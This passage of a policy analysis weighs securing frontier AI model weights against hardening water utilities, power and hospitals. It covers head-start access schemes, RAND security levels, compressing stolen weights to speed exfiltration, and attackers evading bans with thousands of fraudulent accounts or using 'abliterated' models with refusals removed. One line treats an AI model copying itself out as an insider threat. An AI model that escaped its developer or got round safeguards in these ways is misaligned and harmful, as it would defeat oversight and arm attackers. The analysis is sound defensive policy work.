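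Some utilities will be hard to help. Newman reported in the Center for AI Safety essay that CISA often needed subpoenas to find out who owned a vulnerable system, and that owners left most of the problems it detected unfixed that year.

Supporters of hardening can reply that some attackers care which target they hit. A state that wants to cut off water to a naval base can't do so by flooding a town 500 miles away. A government can therefore start with the sites whose failure would do the most harm and for which an attacker has no good substitute. It can also work through the contractors and equipment makers that many small utilities share. Both approaches make the best of limited help, but many small towns would still have to wait for it.

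### Stronger attackers and physical limits

A utility that follows all of today's security advice may still not be safe from much stronger AI models. CISA recommends that remote operators connect through a protected gateway instead of directly to the controller, which stops attackers who scan the internet for exposed controllers and try default passwords. But the gateway is software too, and a model that can discover unknown flaws might find one in it. Once inside an industrial network, AI could patiently map the equipment and look for weaknesses, the co-founder of Frenos told Sabin.

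Steffenson argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that defenders have spent three decades catching up with each new kind of attack, and that AI may open gaps faster than they can close them. He recommends limiting what an intruder could do after getting in, which is the approach of engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US Energy Department lab. The operator first identifies the functions that must not fail, then works out exactly how the system delivers them and redesigns it so that no computer command can cause the worst failures.

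At the pumping station described earlier, an intruder who takes over the controller could keep the pumps running until the tank overflows. An engineer could add a float switch that cuts power to the pumps at a set water level, wired so that the controller can't override it. A mechanical relief valve could open if the pressure in a pipe got too high. Neither device has software to attack, so even a better AI model gives the intruder no way to disable it over a network.

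A mechanical limit could have reduced the harm at the American site where intruders overrode the safety limits in the controller's program, because it would have stayed in place.

The protection is only partial, because the intruder could still cut off a town's water by switching off the pumps, even without bursting a pipe. Spare capacity and manual operation would help, but only if the utility has enough trained staff to run the equipment by hand. An attack on hundreds of towns at once might exhaust the crews and spare parts that neighbouring utilities normally lend each other.

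Cost is another obstacle. Steffenson says redesign is becoming more competitive with ordinary security as spending on the latter keeps rising, but he gives no figures, and his laboratory developed the method he recommends. He acknowledges that operators connected their equipment because it saved money. Many will be reluctant to give up some of those savings to prevent a failure they have never had.

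Hospitals can use this approach less than water utilities can. Backup generators protect patients from a power cut whatever its cause, and a mechanical stop can keep some machines within safe limits. But much of the harm from an attack on a hospital comes from losing information that no physical safeguard can replace, such as a patient's allergies, test results or next dose. Hospitals need copies of their records that intruders can't reach, and staff who have practised working on paper.

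## The view that protecting AI models buys time for repairs

The two cases so far treat AI developers and infrastructure as competing for the same help. A third view is that securing AI models first delays the spread of their capabilities, which gives power companies, water utilities and hospitals time to prepare. On this view, the delay is useful only to the extent that defenders use it to prepare.

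In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap between closed and open-weight models at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called the same period a "defender's window" and warned that it would be brief.

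### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, sets out the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society isn't ready. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must permanently stop dangerous models from spreading. She mainly argues against a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposes tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

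Toner distinguishes two policy targets. The first is the frontier, meaning whichever models are the best at the moment. These need enormous computing clusters, so a government has few builders to watch. The second is a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. A task that at first needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner therefore expects, like Bernardi and colleagues, that a government trying to restrict such a capability would have to police more and more people.

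She would accept that attackers will eventually get the capability, and would use the time before then to prepare. This buffer runs from when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability to when it is widely available. Keeping new models private for a while would make it end later, and better testing and forecasting would make it start earlier without restricting anyone. During the buffer, governments could help infrastructure operators rework their security, encourage companies to build new AI abilities into common security products, and plan for recovery from large attacks.

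Protecting weights fits this strategy as a limited delay, because a thief who copies a model gets the capability before the buffer runs out. Toner says her objections don't apply to pursuit of the frontier, which includes a rival state stealing a model to speed up its own AI research. She considers chip export controls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit who can build the largest clusters.

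This view is weakest on timing. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, that utilities may prove too hard to overhaul, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before, but slowly. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites road safety as a success because deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing, but by then people had been driving for more than half a century.

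### Letting defenders in first

Managed access is one way to use the time gained by protecting AI models. A developer gives selected defenders a capable model before releasing it to the public, so that they can find and fix flaws first. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) places this approach between promoting low-risk capabilities to everyone and denying access to the most dangerous ones by default. Even under denial by default, it proposes giving some defenders priority so that they can prepare for attackers who later get similar capabilities.

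In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave the Mythos model to a small group of organisations, mostly large American firms. OpenAI favoured wider access in tiers. *Beyond Glasswing*, a Lawfare article by Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), explains why a head start helps defenders. AI currently speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them. A software maker has to test each patch, since a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports. The organisations that run the software then have to test the patch again. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can exploit a flaw while defenders are still testing the repair.

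Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modeled this race as a mathematical game in which the attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a patch, and wait for users to install it. When both sides moved from an old model, GPT-4o, to Mythos, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender was barely better off. Giving the defender Mythos 24 weeks before the attacker brought the frequency back down to 0.27.

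The figure of 24 weeks deserves little weight. Five AI personas playing security experts estimated what each model can do, and Landolt and colleagues chose a penalty for delay from the range in which a limited head start is best. The best head start was 12 weeks when the game had one flaw instead of two. The general result is more believable because it follows from the defender having more steps to complete. But the game assumes that a patch reaches every user within nine weeks, which many small utilities may not manage.

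Ee and Kraprayoon warn that a head start is easy to waste. They compare it to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because the vaccines were weaker and too few elderly people had taken them. They want governments to decide which defenders to help first, based on how many customers their products reach and how much harm their failure would do. National laboratories could then test AI tools on simulated control systems, and engineers could install them at utilities and hospitals. One US government programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals.

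IAPS, the think tank where Kraprayoon works, says in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that infrastructure operators have had less of the head start than technology companies. Operators still benefit when Microsoft or Cisco fixes a product they use, if they install the update. But Glasswing does not protect a pump controller that still has its default password.

### Whom the limits slow down

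Critics of managed access usually object that it slows defenders too, perhaps more than it slows attackers. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A state agency might steal a model, distil one or build its own, but a small water utility will do none of these, so it has to wait for access.

Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a head start works, meaning that a defender has protection in place before capable attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

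μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ and λ are the yearly rates at which defenders deploy protection and attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. The first part is the defender's chance of winning the race if it had no time limit. The second is the chance that one side finishes before the public release. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4). A one-year head start then works only 11% of the time, and making it longer would hardly help. With the speeds swapped, the same year would work about 88% of the time. The rates are illustrative, but they show that we can't judge how useful a head start is from its length without measuring how quickly defenders act.

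Safeguards can slow defenders too, as Hugging Face found after the July break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that after switching to an open-weight model, the company could analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Because the company ran the model itself, the attackers' data and its own exposed credentials also stayed in-house. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026). Hugging Face hosts open models, so he has an interest in promoting them. The disclosure is more restrained, saying that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models and advising defenders to have a model ready on their own machines before an attack.

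Programmes for defenders haven't ended the complaint. Some researchers say limits on the defenders' tier of Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme, leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models stripped of safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch. Aspen Digital adds that organisations now have to plan for a government or a vendor cutting off their access altogether.

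Supporters of managed access reply that it should include more defenders and give them more help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September 2026, promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's national cyber response team has already used the company's models to help find six flaws in router software, and that the maker's fixes stopped attacks the team had observed. That is the company's own account, and a national cyber team has skills that most hospitals lack.

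Another reply is that most defenders don't need the best model. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, a former Google Cloud security chief says companies can already find plenty of flaws with cheaper models. The security company Aisle found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in the widely used program Curl, while Mythos Preview found one. This answers the complaint about access but also weakens the case for restricting the best models, because attackers can use cheaper ones too. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and treats the argument over access as already settled by events.

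Restricting access to AI models can still help if many attackers are unskilled. Commey's model separates determined attackers, who will look for a substitute, from opportunists, who mostly use whatever is easy to get. Restrictions do little against determined attackers if substitutes are plentiful, but they can hold back opportunists. When Commey varied the assumptions, controlled access came out best where opportunistic misuse was severe and determined attackers were slow to find substitutes. Releasing the weights came out best under other assumptions, so settling the dispute with this model would require better measurements.

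A head start can also end when another developer releases an open-weight model with similar abilities. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to its open-weight model GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons. If other open-weight developers also delay their releases, closed models will keep their lead for longer, even if their own security does not improve.

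Most of this dispute is about who may use a model. Protecting the weights from theft adds little burden for a utility, which can use a model without holding a copy. It adds more for a defender that, like Hugging Face, needs to run a model privately.

### A worked comparison with invented numbers

The following sum is an illustration. All its numbers are invented, and it counts only damage from cyberattacks.

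- Securing developers saves: cut in the chance of theft × protected lead in months × extra damage per month once attackers hold the capability.
- Hardening saves: share of damage prevented × months in which attackers hold the capability × the same monthly damage.

Suppose a new model would let attackers do an extra $10 billion of damage a month, and a free model will match it in six months. If better security at the developer lowers the chance of an early theft from 40% to 10%, it prevents an average of $18 billion in damage (0.3 × 6 × $10 billion).

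Once the free model arrives, attackers have an advantage for 36 months, until newer equipment and software remove it. Hardening prevents 10% of the $10 billion in damage each month, saving $36 billion over that period, twice as much.

The two options save the same amount when the protected lead is 12 months, because 0.3 × 12 and 0.1 × 36 both equal 3.6. With a longer lead, securing developers saves more. The table changes one input at a time and shows where to find the evidence on each.

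| Input | Change | Securing developers saves | Hardening saves | Evidence on this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of theft | 0.3 to 0.6 | $36 billion | $36 billion | Whether model weights can be kept from thieves |
| Protected lead | 6 to 12 months | $36 billion | $36 billion | How much a theft would add to what attackers can already get |
| Extra damage per month | $10 billion to $20 billion | $36 billion | $72 billion | How much harm attacks on power, water and hospitals can do |
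| Share of damage prevented | 10% to 5% | $18 billion | $18 billion | How fast and at what cost each side can be hardened |
| Months attackers hold the capability | 36 to 18 | $18 billion | $18 billion | How fast and at what cost each side can be hardened |

The monthly damage can't change which should come first, because it multiplies the benefits of both. Someone who believes attacks will be ten times worse than expected has reason to spend more on both, but not to change the order. Any of the other four inputs can produce a tie if it is wrong by a factor of two, and nobody knows them that accurately. The share of damage prevented is especially uncertain, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to make society more resilient to AI uneven and largely untested.

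Some of the calculation's assumptions favour protecting developers. It assumes that the theft happens on the first day of the lead. If the theft were equally likely on any day, half the lead would remain on average, and preventing the theft would save $9 billion. The calculation also assumes that a single thief could do as much damage as all attackers together. A state that kept the model to itself might do only a third as much, which would cut the original $18 billion to $6 billion. The damage also depends on how many chips the thief has, because a thief with fewer chips can run fewer attacks at once.

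The calculation also favours hardening by counting it as effective from the first month. If the repairs were finished a year late, they would cover 24 months and save $24 billion.

### How each measure changes the value of the other

The $18 billion gain depends on defenders using the six months. The calculation assumes that defenders catch up on the same date whether or not an early theft occurs, so the theft gives attackers 42 months with the capability instead of 36. If utilities instead did nothing until the attacks began and then needed 36 months to catch up, preventing the theft would only delay the same 36 months of attacks by half a year. Society would then gain almost none of the $18 billion.

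The delay can also make repairs more effective. Intruders who get in before a repair may keep their access afterwards, and staff dealing with attacks have less time for upgrades. Suppose hardening prevents 10% of the damage if it begins with six quiet months, but only 5% after an early theft. It would save $36 billion without a theft and $18 billion with one. Cutting the chance of theft by 0.3 would then add 0.3 times the $18 billion difference, or $5.4 billion, to the expected savings from hardening.

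Hardening utilities has a smaller effect in the other direction, reducing the value of protecting models because a thief can do less damage to well-defended utilities. If hardening already prevented 10% of the harm during the lead, stopping the theft would save $16.2 billion instead of $18 billion. A government that hardened its infrastructure almost perfectly would gain little from protecting models against cyber misuse.

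### What the sum leaves out

Costs are the largest omission for anyone setting a budget. If securing developers cost $1 billion and hardening infrastructure cost $30 billion, the first would leave a net gain of $17 billion and the second only $6 billion. The cost of the next step also matters more than the average cost. Replacing default passwords costs far less than rebuilding a control system, so a sensible budget might pay for the cheap repairs first, then better security at developers, then the expensive repairs.

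The $18 billion figure also leaves out harm outside computer systems, including help with biological weapons. Early access for defenders suits hacking because finding a flaw also helps someone fix it. Just Security cautions that other dangerous capabilities may need a different response. If biological threats can't be countered as quickly, protecting the weights from theft matters more than that figure suggests.

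Average losses don't show how much of the risk comes from rare disasters. A 1% chance each month of a $1 trillion disaster has the same average cost as a steady $10 billion a month, but a country might pay far more to avoid the disaster. Taking this into account could favour securing either AI developers or infrastructure first. Mechanical limits on pumps and generators may prevent some of the worst physical failures, but they wouldn't stop a catastrophe that didn't involve infrastructure.

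Finally, the calculation assumes that a thief's advantage ends when a free model catches up. A state with enough chips could use the stolen model to help build a better one, and might still be ahead when the original was obsolete. How much this adds to the case for securing developers first depends partly on whether protecting data centres and the chip supply can deny the thief the computing power.

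## Whether model weights can be kept from thieves

The worked comparison in the previous section assumed that better security could cut the chance of an early theft from 40% to 10%. Nobody has measured either number. The best available substitutes are expert judgements about which attackers a given defence should stop, a draft standard for the strongest defence, and calculations of how fast someone could move a large file out of a building. Some evidence also comes from what several people reached in 2026 when they got into AI companies or allegedly spied on them from inside.

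### How RAND built its scale

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed about 30 people, including government security specialists, security staff at AI companies and experts on insider threats. From the interviews and published cases, it listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to a model's weights. Most, such as stealing passwords, exploiting outdated software and tampering with a supplier's product, are familiar from other break-ins. Some need no computer skills. For example, a spy agency can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own agent hired. RAND included a method if someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely, or if several vouched for cases that are not public.

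The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each of the five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company. If a class scored above 1 on a method, RAND required the security level meant to stop that class to include protection against that method. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for every class up to criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees but higher for states, so defences against those eight become necessary only at SL4 or SL5.

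Each level's benchmark lists the minimum measures that a system at that level would probably need. The benchmarks are based on consultation with experts, not trial attacks, so they are only as reliable as the experts' opinions. The experts agreed on how to stop amateurs and opportunists but disagreed on how to stop states. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would keep out every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

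RAND concludes that strong security in one place doesn't make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one route. For example, excellent encryption won't stop a thief who can steal a less protected copy from another server. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact scores.

### From SL3 to SL5

At SL3, a developer assumes that an attacker may already be inside, as an employee or posing as one. It gives fewer people access to the weights and has them work through software that lets them use the model without copying it. Some experts said the weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

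A company at SL3 can still operate much like other technology companies, but one at SL5 can't:

| | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 8 |
| Location of the weights | Dedicated devices under central management | A network with no outside connection, except for models in commercial use |
| Staff access | Restricted software, with approval for sensitive actions | Supervision for everyone |
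| Suppliers | Security that matches the developer's own | Only the developer itself or an extremely reliable source |
| Conflict between security and uptime | No general rule | Security comes first |

SL4 is in between, with four layers. From that level on, the developer builds its most critical protections into hardware rather than relying on software, because a state agency may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

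The exception for commercial models matters a great deal. RAND did not think the products available in 2024 could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It called for more research into how a developer could serve customers while meeting SL5. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the group behind the SL5 standard, treated it as an open question whether a developer could run a model for users at SL5 at all.

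SL5 therefore suits a model that a company keeps for its own research better than one it sells. This conflicts with managed access, because utilities and hospitals can benefit from a model only if they can connect to it, and every connection makes complete isolation harder.

### What the 2026 standard asks for

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers only the parts of SL5 that a company has to start years in advance. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI developers, government and data centre companies contributed to it, including security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI. Contributors did not necessarily endorse the whole document.

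The buildings would follow an adapted version of the American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding contains the equipment's radio emissions, and a pair of interlocking doors admits one person at a time. Staff can't bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

Inside this area, the computers that hold the weights are in another isolated network called a weight enclave. An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and approved, so researchers can't experiment with new code inside it. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may link it to another enclave, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across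 several sites, which developers may want to do for very large training runs.

The chips need changes too, since the weights are unencrypted inside them while the model runs. The standard calls for chips that stop even their own host computer from reading their memory, encrypt the data they send each other and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for some of this protection, and the security claims for commercial chips generally exclude physical attacks. Designers have to build these features in before manufacturing starts, so a developer that requests them once a chip is on sale will have to wait for a later chip.

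Staff would fall into five levels of trust, with background checks repeated every 13 to 18 months. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. People in sensitive jobs would report contacts with foreigners, and those in the most sensitive jobs would accept limits on where they work afterwards. Private companies can't investigate their employees as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5.

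They aim for 2028 or 2029 because they think a developer might need this protection then. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive has suggested that AI may soon build its own successor. A company with such a system couldn't put up the buildings or redesign the chips in a few months. The goal is for a developer to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer could prepare on schedule and still decide that SL5 wasn't worth the loss of convenience and speed.

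### Where developers stand

Developers don't publish their security levels, so the public has only estimates. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few had perhaps begun some SL4 measures, and that others were much further behind. The later estimate of roughly SL3 in *Closing the AI Security Gap* is consistent with some progress, but both estimates are too rough to show it. Thiergart leads an effort to promote stronger security, so she has some interest in describing the gap as large.

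The least secure developers may matter more than the average. Suppose, as an invented example, that five companies have similar models. Four of them each have a 5% chance of having their weights stolen this year, and the fifth has a 30% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 43%. Halving the risk at each of the first four companies lowers it only to 37%, while cutting the fifth's risk to 5% lowers it to 23%. This suggests that a government with limited help to offer should start with the least secure company at the frontier, which may not be the one with the best model.

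### Limits on outgoing data

Frontier models take up terabytes, which helps defenders because a thief needs much longer to send that much data than to send a password or a short document. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which takes about 93 days to send at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second and about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second.

The SL5 standard calls for hardware that physically can't send data out of an enclave holding model weights faster than a fixed limit. The limit slows theft however the intruder got in, even if nobody has noticed them. It would also slow an AI model that tried to copy itself out, which the standard treats as a kind of insider threat.

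Delaying a thief is most useful if the defenders are likely to notice the theft in the meantime. Suppose they have a 5% chance of discovering the intruder each day. A thief who needs 93 days escapes discovery less than 1% of the time (0.95^93), while one who needs six days escapes it about 74% of the time.

Six days is about what the thief would need after shrinking the file to a sixteenth of its size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could compress a model much further than a company normally would, because the thief can afford to repair the damaged copy later. They estimate that compression by a factor of 16 to 100 is possible, which could cut the time for a theft from months to days. Applied to the one-terabyte example, their range gives these times:

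| Limit on outgoing data | Uncompressed | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |

The experiments support the lower end of that range better than the upper end, and only for a small model. Compression made a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) about 16 times smaller, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters became about ten times smaller, but its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on a test where guessing earns about 25%. The larger model had received much less repair training, which may explain part of the loss. Brown and colleagues also saw signs that bigger models are easier to compress, but they didn't fully test how well a large model works after compression.

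The reduction from months to days is a calculation for a model the size of GPT-4, and it assumes the intruder is already on the server and must hide the theft in ordinary traffic. The result depends heavily on what the service sends its customers. With the study's assumptions set in the thief's favour, compressing the weights by a factor of 32 cuts the time needed to steal them from about four months to four days if customers receive text and images. If customers receive only text, the time falls from about 16 years to six months. A developer that adds images, voice or video to its service may therefore make its model easier to steal, unless it separates the machines that hold the weights from those that send out the large files.

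Brown and colleagues tested three defences. Training a model to be harder to compress raised its compressed size by only 3% to 10%. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, was promising, but a determined thief could undo much of the rearrangement. The third defence was a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, but nobody tried to remove it deliberately.

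They consider the hidden mark the most attractive of the three because it is cheap and works well. It can help a developer trace a leak or prove ownership in court, but only after the theft and only if someone finds the copy. If a state runs a stolen model on its own machines, the developer may never find it.

A developer could make up for compression by lowering the limit. If the file is 16 times smaller, a limit 16 times lower restores the original delay. But the limit must leave room for the text sent to customers. Brown and colleagues assume that a popular service sends 100 million people ten pages of text each a day, which adds up to about 3 terabytes, nearly the size of the model they consider. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this trade-off. Some thought limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others expected them to fail and seriously harm the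 business. Both could be right about different companies, because a developer that uses a model only in-house can set a much lower limit than one with millions of customers.

Limits on network traffic don't stop an employee from leaving with a disk, so the standard also restricts who can enter the room and bars them from entering alone.

### Three cases in 2026

In July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal systems in less than 72 hours, according to the news site Infobae. They started from OpenAI's public developer forum and reached a store of internal code, but they did not reach a model. They spent less than $3,000 on AI tools, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward for reporting the flaws.

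In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a television in a meeting room used by executives. The engineer was allegedly after conversations rather than model files. The accusation is unproven, but SL3 is supposed to stop the kind of insider it describes.

Later that month The Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security start-up only a few months old, had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral says its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way to access meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and staff messages about advanced models. They got in through flaws in business software that many other companies use.

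Anthropic disputes parts of this account. It confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company did not confirm the more sensitive categories that Cathedral listed. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Anthropic's source code, model weights and customers' conversations with its models were untouched. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security danger and of breaking the rules of its reward programme by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum.

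Cathedral also benefits from a frightening report. It had raised $160 million and already had contracts with three federal agencies, according to Inc. Russia. ExecutiveBiz reports that it plans to sell the US government tools for both attack and defence. But Alex Stamos, an outside specialist who reviewed the findings at the newspaper's request, considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have done much better. Anthropic has also confirmed that the intruders got in, though how far they got is disputed.

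Infobae concludes that every AI developer is two companies, one that builds models under tight security and one that pays salaries and sells licences with the same software as any other business. It says the tight security held in all three cases. That goes further than the evidence, since nothing in these accounts suggests that Hacktron or the engineer tried to reach any weights. Cathedral's case offers slightly more support, because Anthropic says its researchers spent days failing to break into the company's own software before they turned to other suppliers' products. The cases are good evidence that developers' ordinary business systems are vulnerable, but they provide little evidence of how well the weights are protected.

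RAND's scale may also need updating. According to RAND, SL2 should stop attackers who have up to about $10,000 and several weeks. Hacktron spent less than a third of that and reached OpenAI's internal code in three days. This doesn't show that OpenAI falls below SL2, which concerns the weights rather than every system in the company. But AI tools now let a small team do more with the same budget than RAND could assume in 2024, so a defence designed for the old budgets may stop fewer attackers than its level implies.

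None of the three cases is a confirmed theft of frontier weights. The publicly known losses RAND counts are the Meta and Mistral leaks described earlier. A short list of known thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because state-backed intruders often stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that most top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

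### Why know-how is harder to guard

The break-ins that didn't reach the weights may still have exposed developers' training methods, which are also valuable. Hacktron reached internal code, Cathedral says it could reach staff messages, and the engineer allegedly recorded meetings. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal this kind of know-how, compared with the 38 RAND had earlier listed for weights. As the earlier example of an overheard phone call suggests, computer security alone can't protect this know-how.

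A limit on outgoing data doesn't protect methods either. A valuable method may fit in a few lines of code, and even a 10-kilobyte file passes through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in less than a tenth of a second. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. A frontier model would be harder to steal than those documents if the developer kept it in a guarded enclave.

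The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the know-how so that few people hold a complete picture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of it. The lower levels extend ordinary office security and limit information to those who need it. The highest may require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These measures interfere with research much more than protecting the weights does, because researchers improve models partly by telling each other what worked. Thiergart warns that the strict separation common in American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

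This weakness mainly affects the argument about rival states, because they could still steal research methods even if the weights were perfectly secure. Most criminals can't train a model with stolen methods, so guarding the weights against them remains worthwhile even if the methods leak.

### Whether any security can stop a determined state

Sceptics say that a sufficiently determined state will always get in, so developers should plan for theft instead of spending heavily to prevent it. Past breaches give this view some support. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme among those that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The leading states also operate on a scale that no company can match. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million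 a year on its cyber operations.

A state agency may also be able to reuse, for almost nothing, a tool that would cost a newcomer $500,000 to develop. The price of breaking in is therefore a poor guide to whether a state will try. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign government working in secret. A developer would have even less protection against its own government, which can use legal powers or force.

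People usually reply that making theft more expensive would still stop most thieves. Thiergart calls the effort about three years late but says better security could make attacks much more expensive. Under RAND's definitions, the leading countries can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should mostly stop, but they give only a handful enough resources to require SL5. To steal from a developer at SL4, a state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations, which it might prefer to use against a rival's military.

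Suppose the invented 40% chance of theft consists of 10 percentage points from criminals and insiders, 20 from routine state operations and 10 from top-priority ones. A perfect SL3 would reduce the chance to 30%, and a perfect SL4 to 10%. A developer would then need SL4 to achieve the cut assumed in the previous section, but wouldn't have to wait for SL5. Real defences would achieve less. The benefit would also be smaller if developers have already reached SL3, because they would already have removed the first 10 points.

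Security may also not need to hold for long, because the lead it protects is short. If a state needs a year to steal a model that a free model will match in six months, the delay protects other targets almost as well as complete prevention would. Delay is enough only if the defenders eventually remove the intruder, because someone who spends a year getting in and then stays can take the next model on the day the developer finishes it.

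Criminals and disgruntled employees are the thieves most likely to spread a stolen model, and SL3 should stop both, so the argument about cost is strongest for them. Raising the weaker developers to SL3 and the leading ones to SL4 could therefore prevent much of the theft that would give many attackers a model at once.

It would do less against a rival state that wants the model for its own AI research and will use one of its best operations to steal it. Only SL5 is meant to stop that kind of attack. Developers who begin preparing now might have the option of SL5 in 2028 or 2029. Until then, they would have to rely on the state choosing another target or being caught before it finished.

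## How much a theft would add to what attackers can already get

Attackers can already rent a closed model and try to get around its safeguards, download an open-weight model, or distil a closed model into one of their own. Stealing a frontier model gives them only its advantage over the best of these options, so the multiplier argument depends on how large that advantage is.

### Renting a closed model

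Renting access to a model is the easiest way for attackers to use one, because they need only an account and the model runs on the developer's chips. The intruders at the Mexican water utility used Claude this way.

An attacker who uses a model through its developer may lose access halfway through an operation, and the developer may have a record of what they asked. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A spy agency has good reason not to send details of its targets to an American company.

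Bans don't keep out people who can open enough accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The requests came from Moonshot's own customers, so they are weak evidence of how often a request for help with an attack would get past the filters.

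*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the abilities of American models with their outer filters switched off. Such scores reflect roughly what a thief could do with a stolen model, but they overstate what a customer could use for an attack.

Some of the models most useful to attackers are not available to the general public, as was the case with Mythos. A weaker model can make up part of the difference with a good harness, the software that connects a model to tools and keeps track of its work. Aspen Digital reports that Niels Provos used one to reproduce Mythos's findings with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both commercially available. Repeating a known result is usually easier than getting it first, so this doesn't show that the weaker models are equal to Mythos.

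### Downloading an open-weight model

An attacker who runs a downloaded model privately avoids monitoring and bans, and may not have to remove the safeguards because others have already done it. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop them refusing requests.

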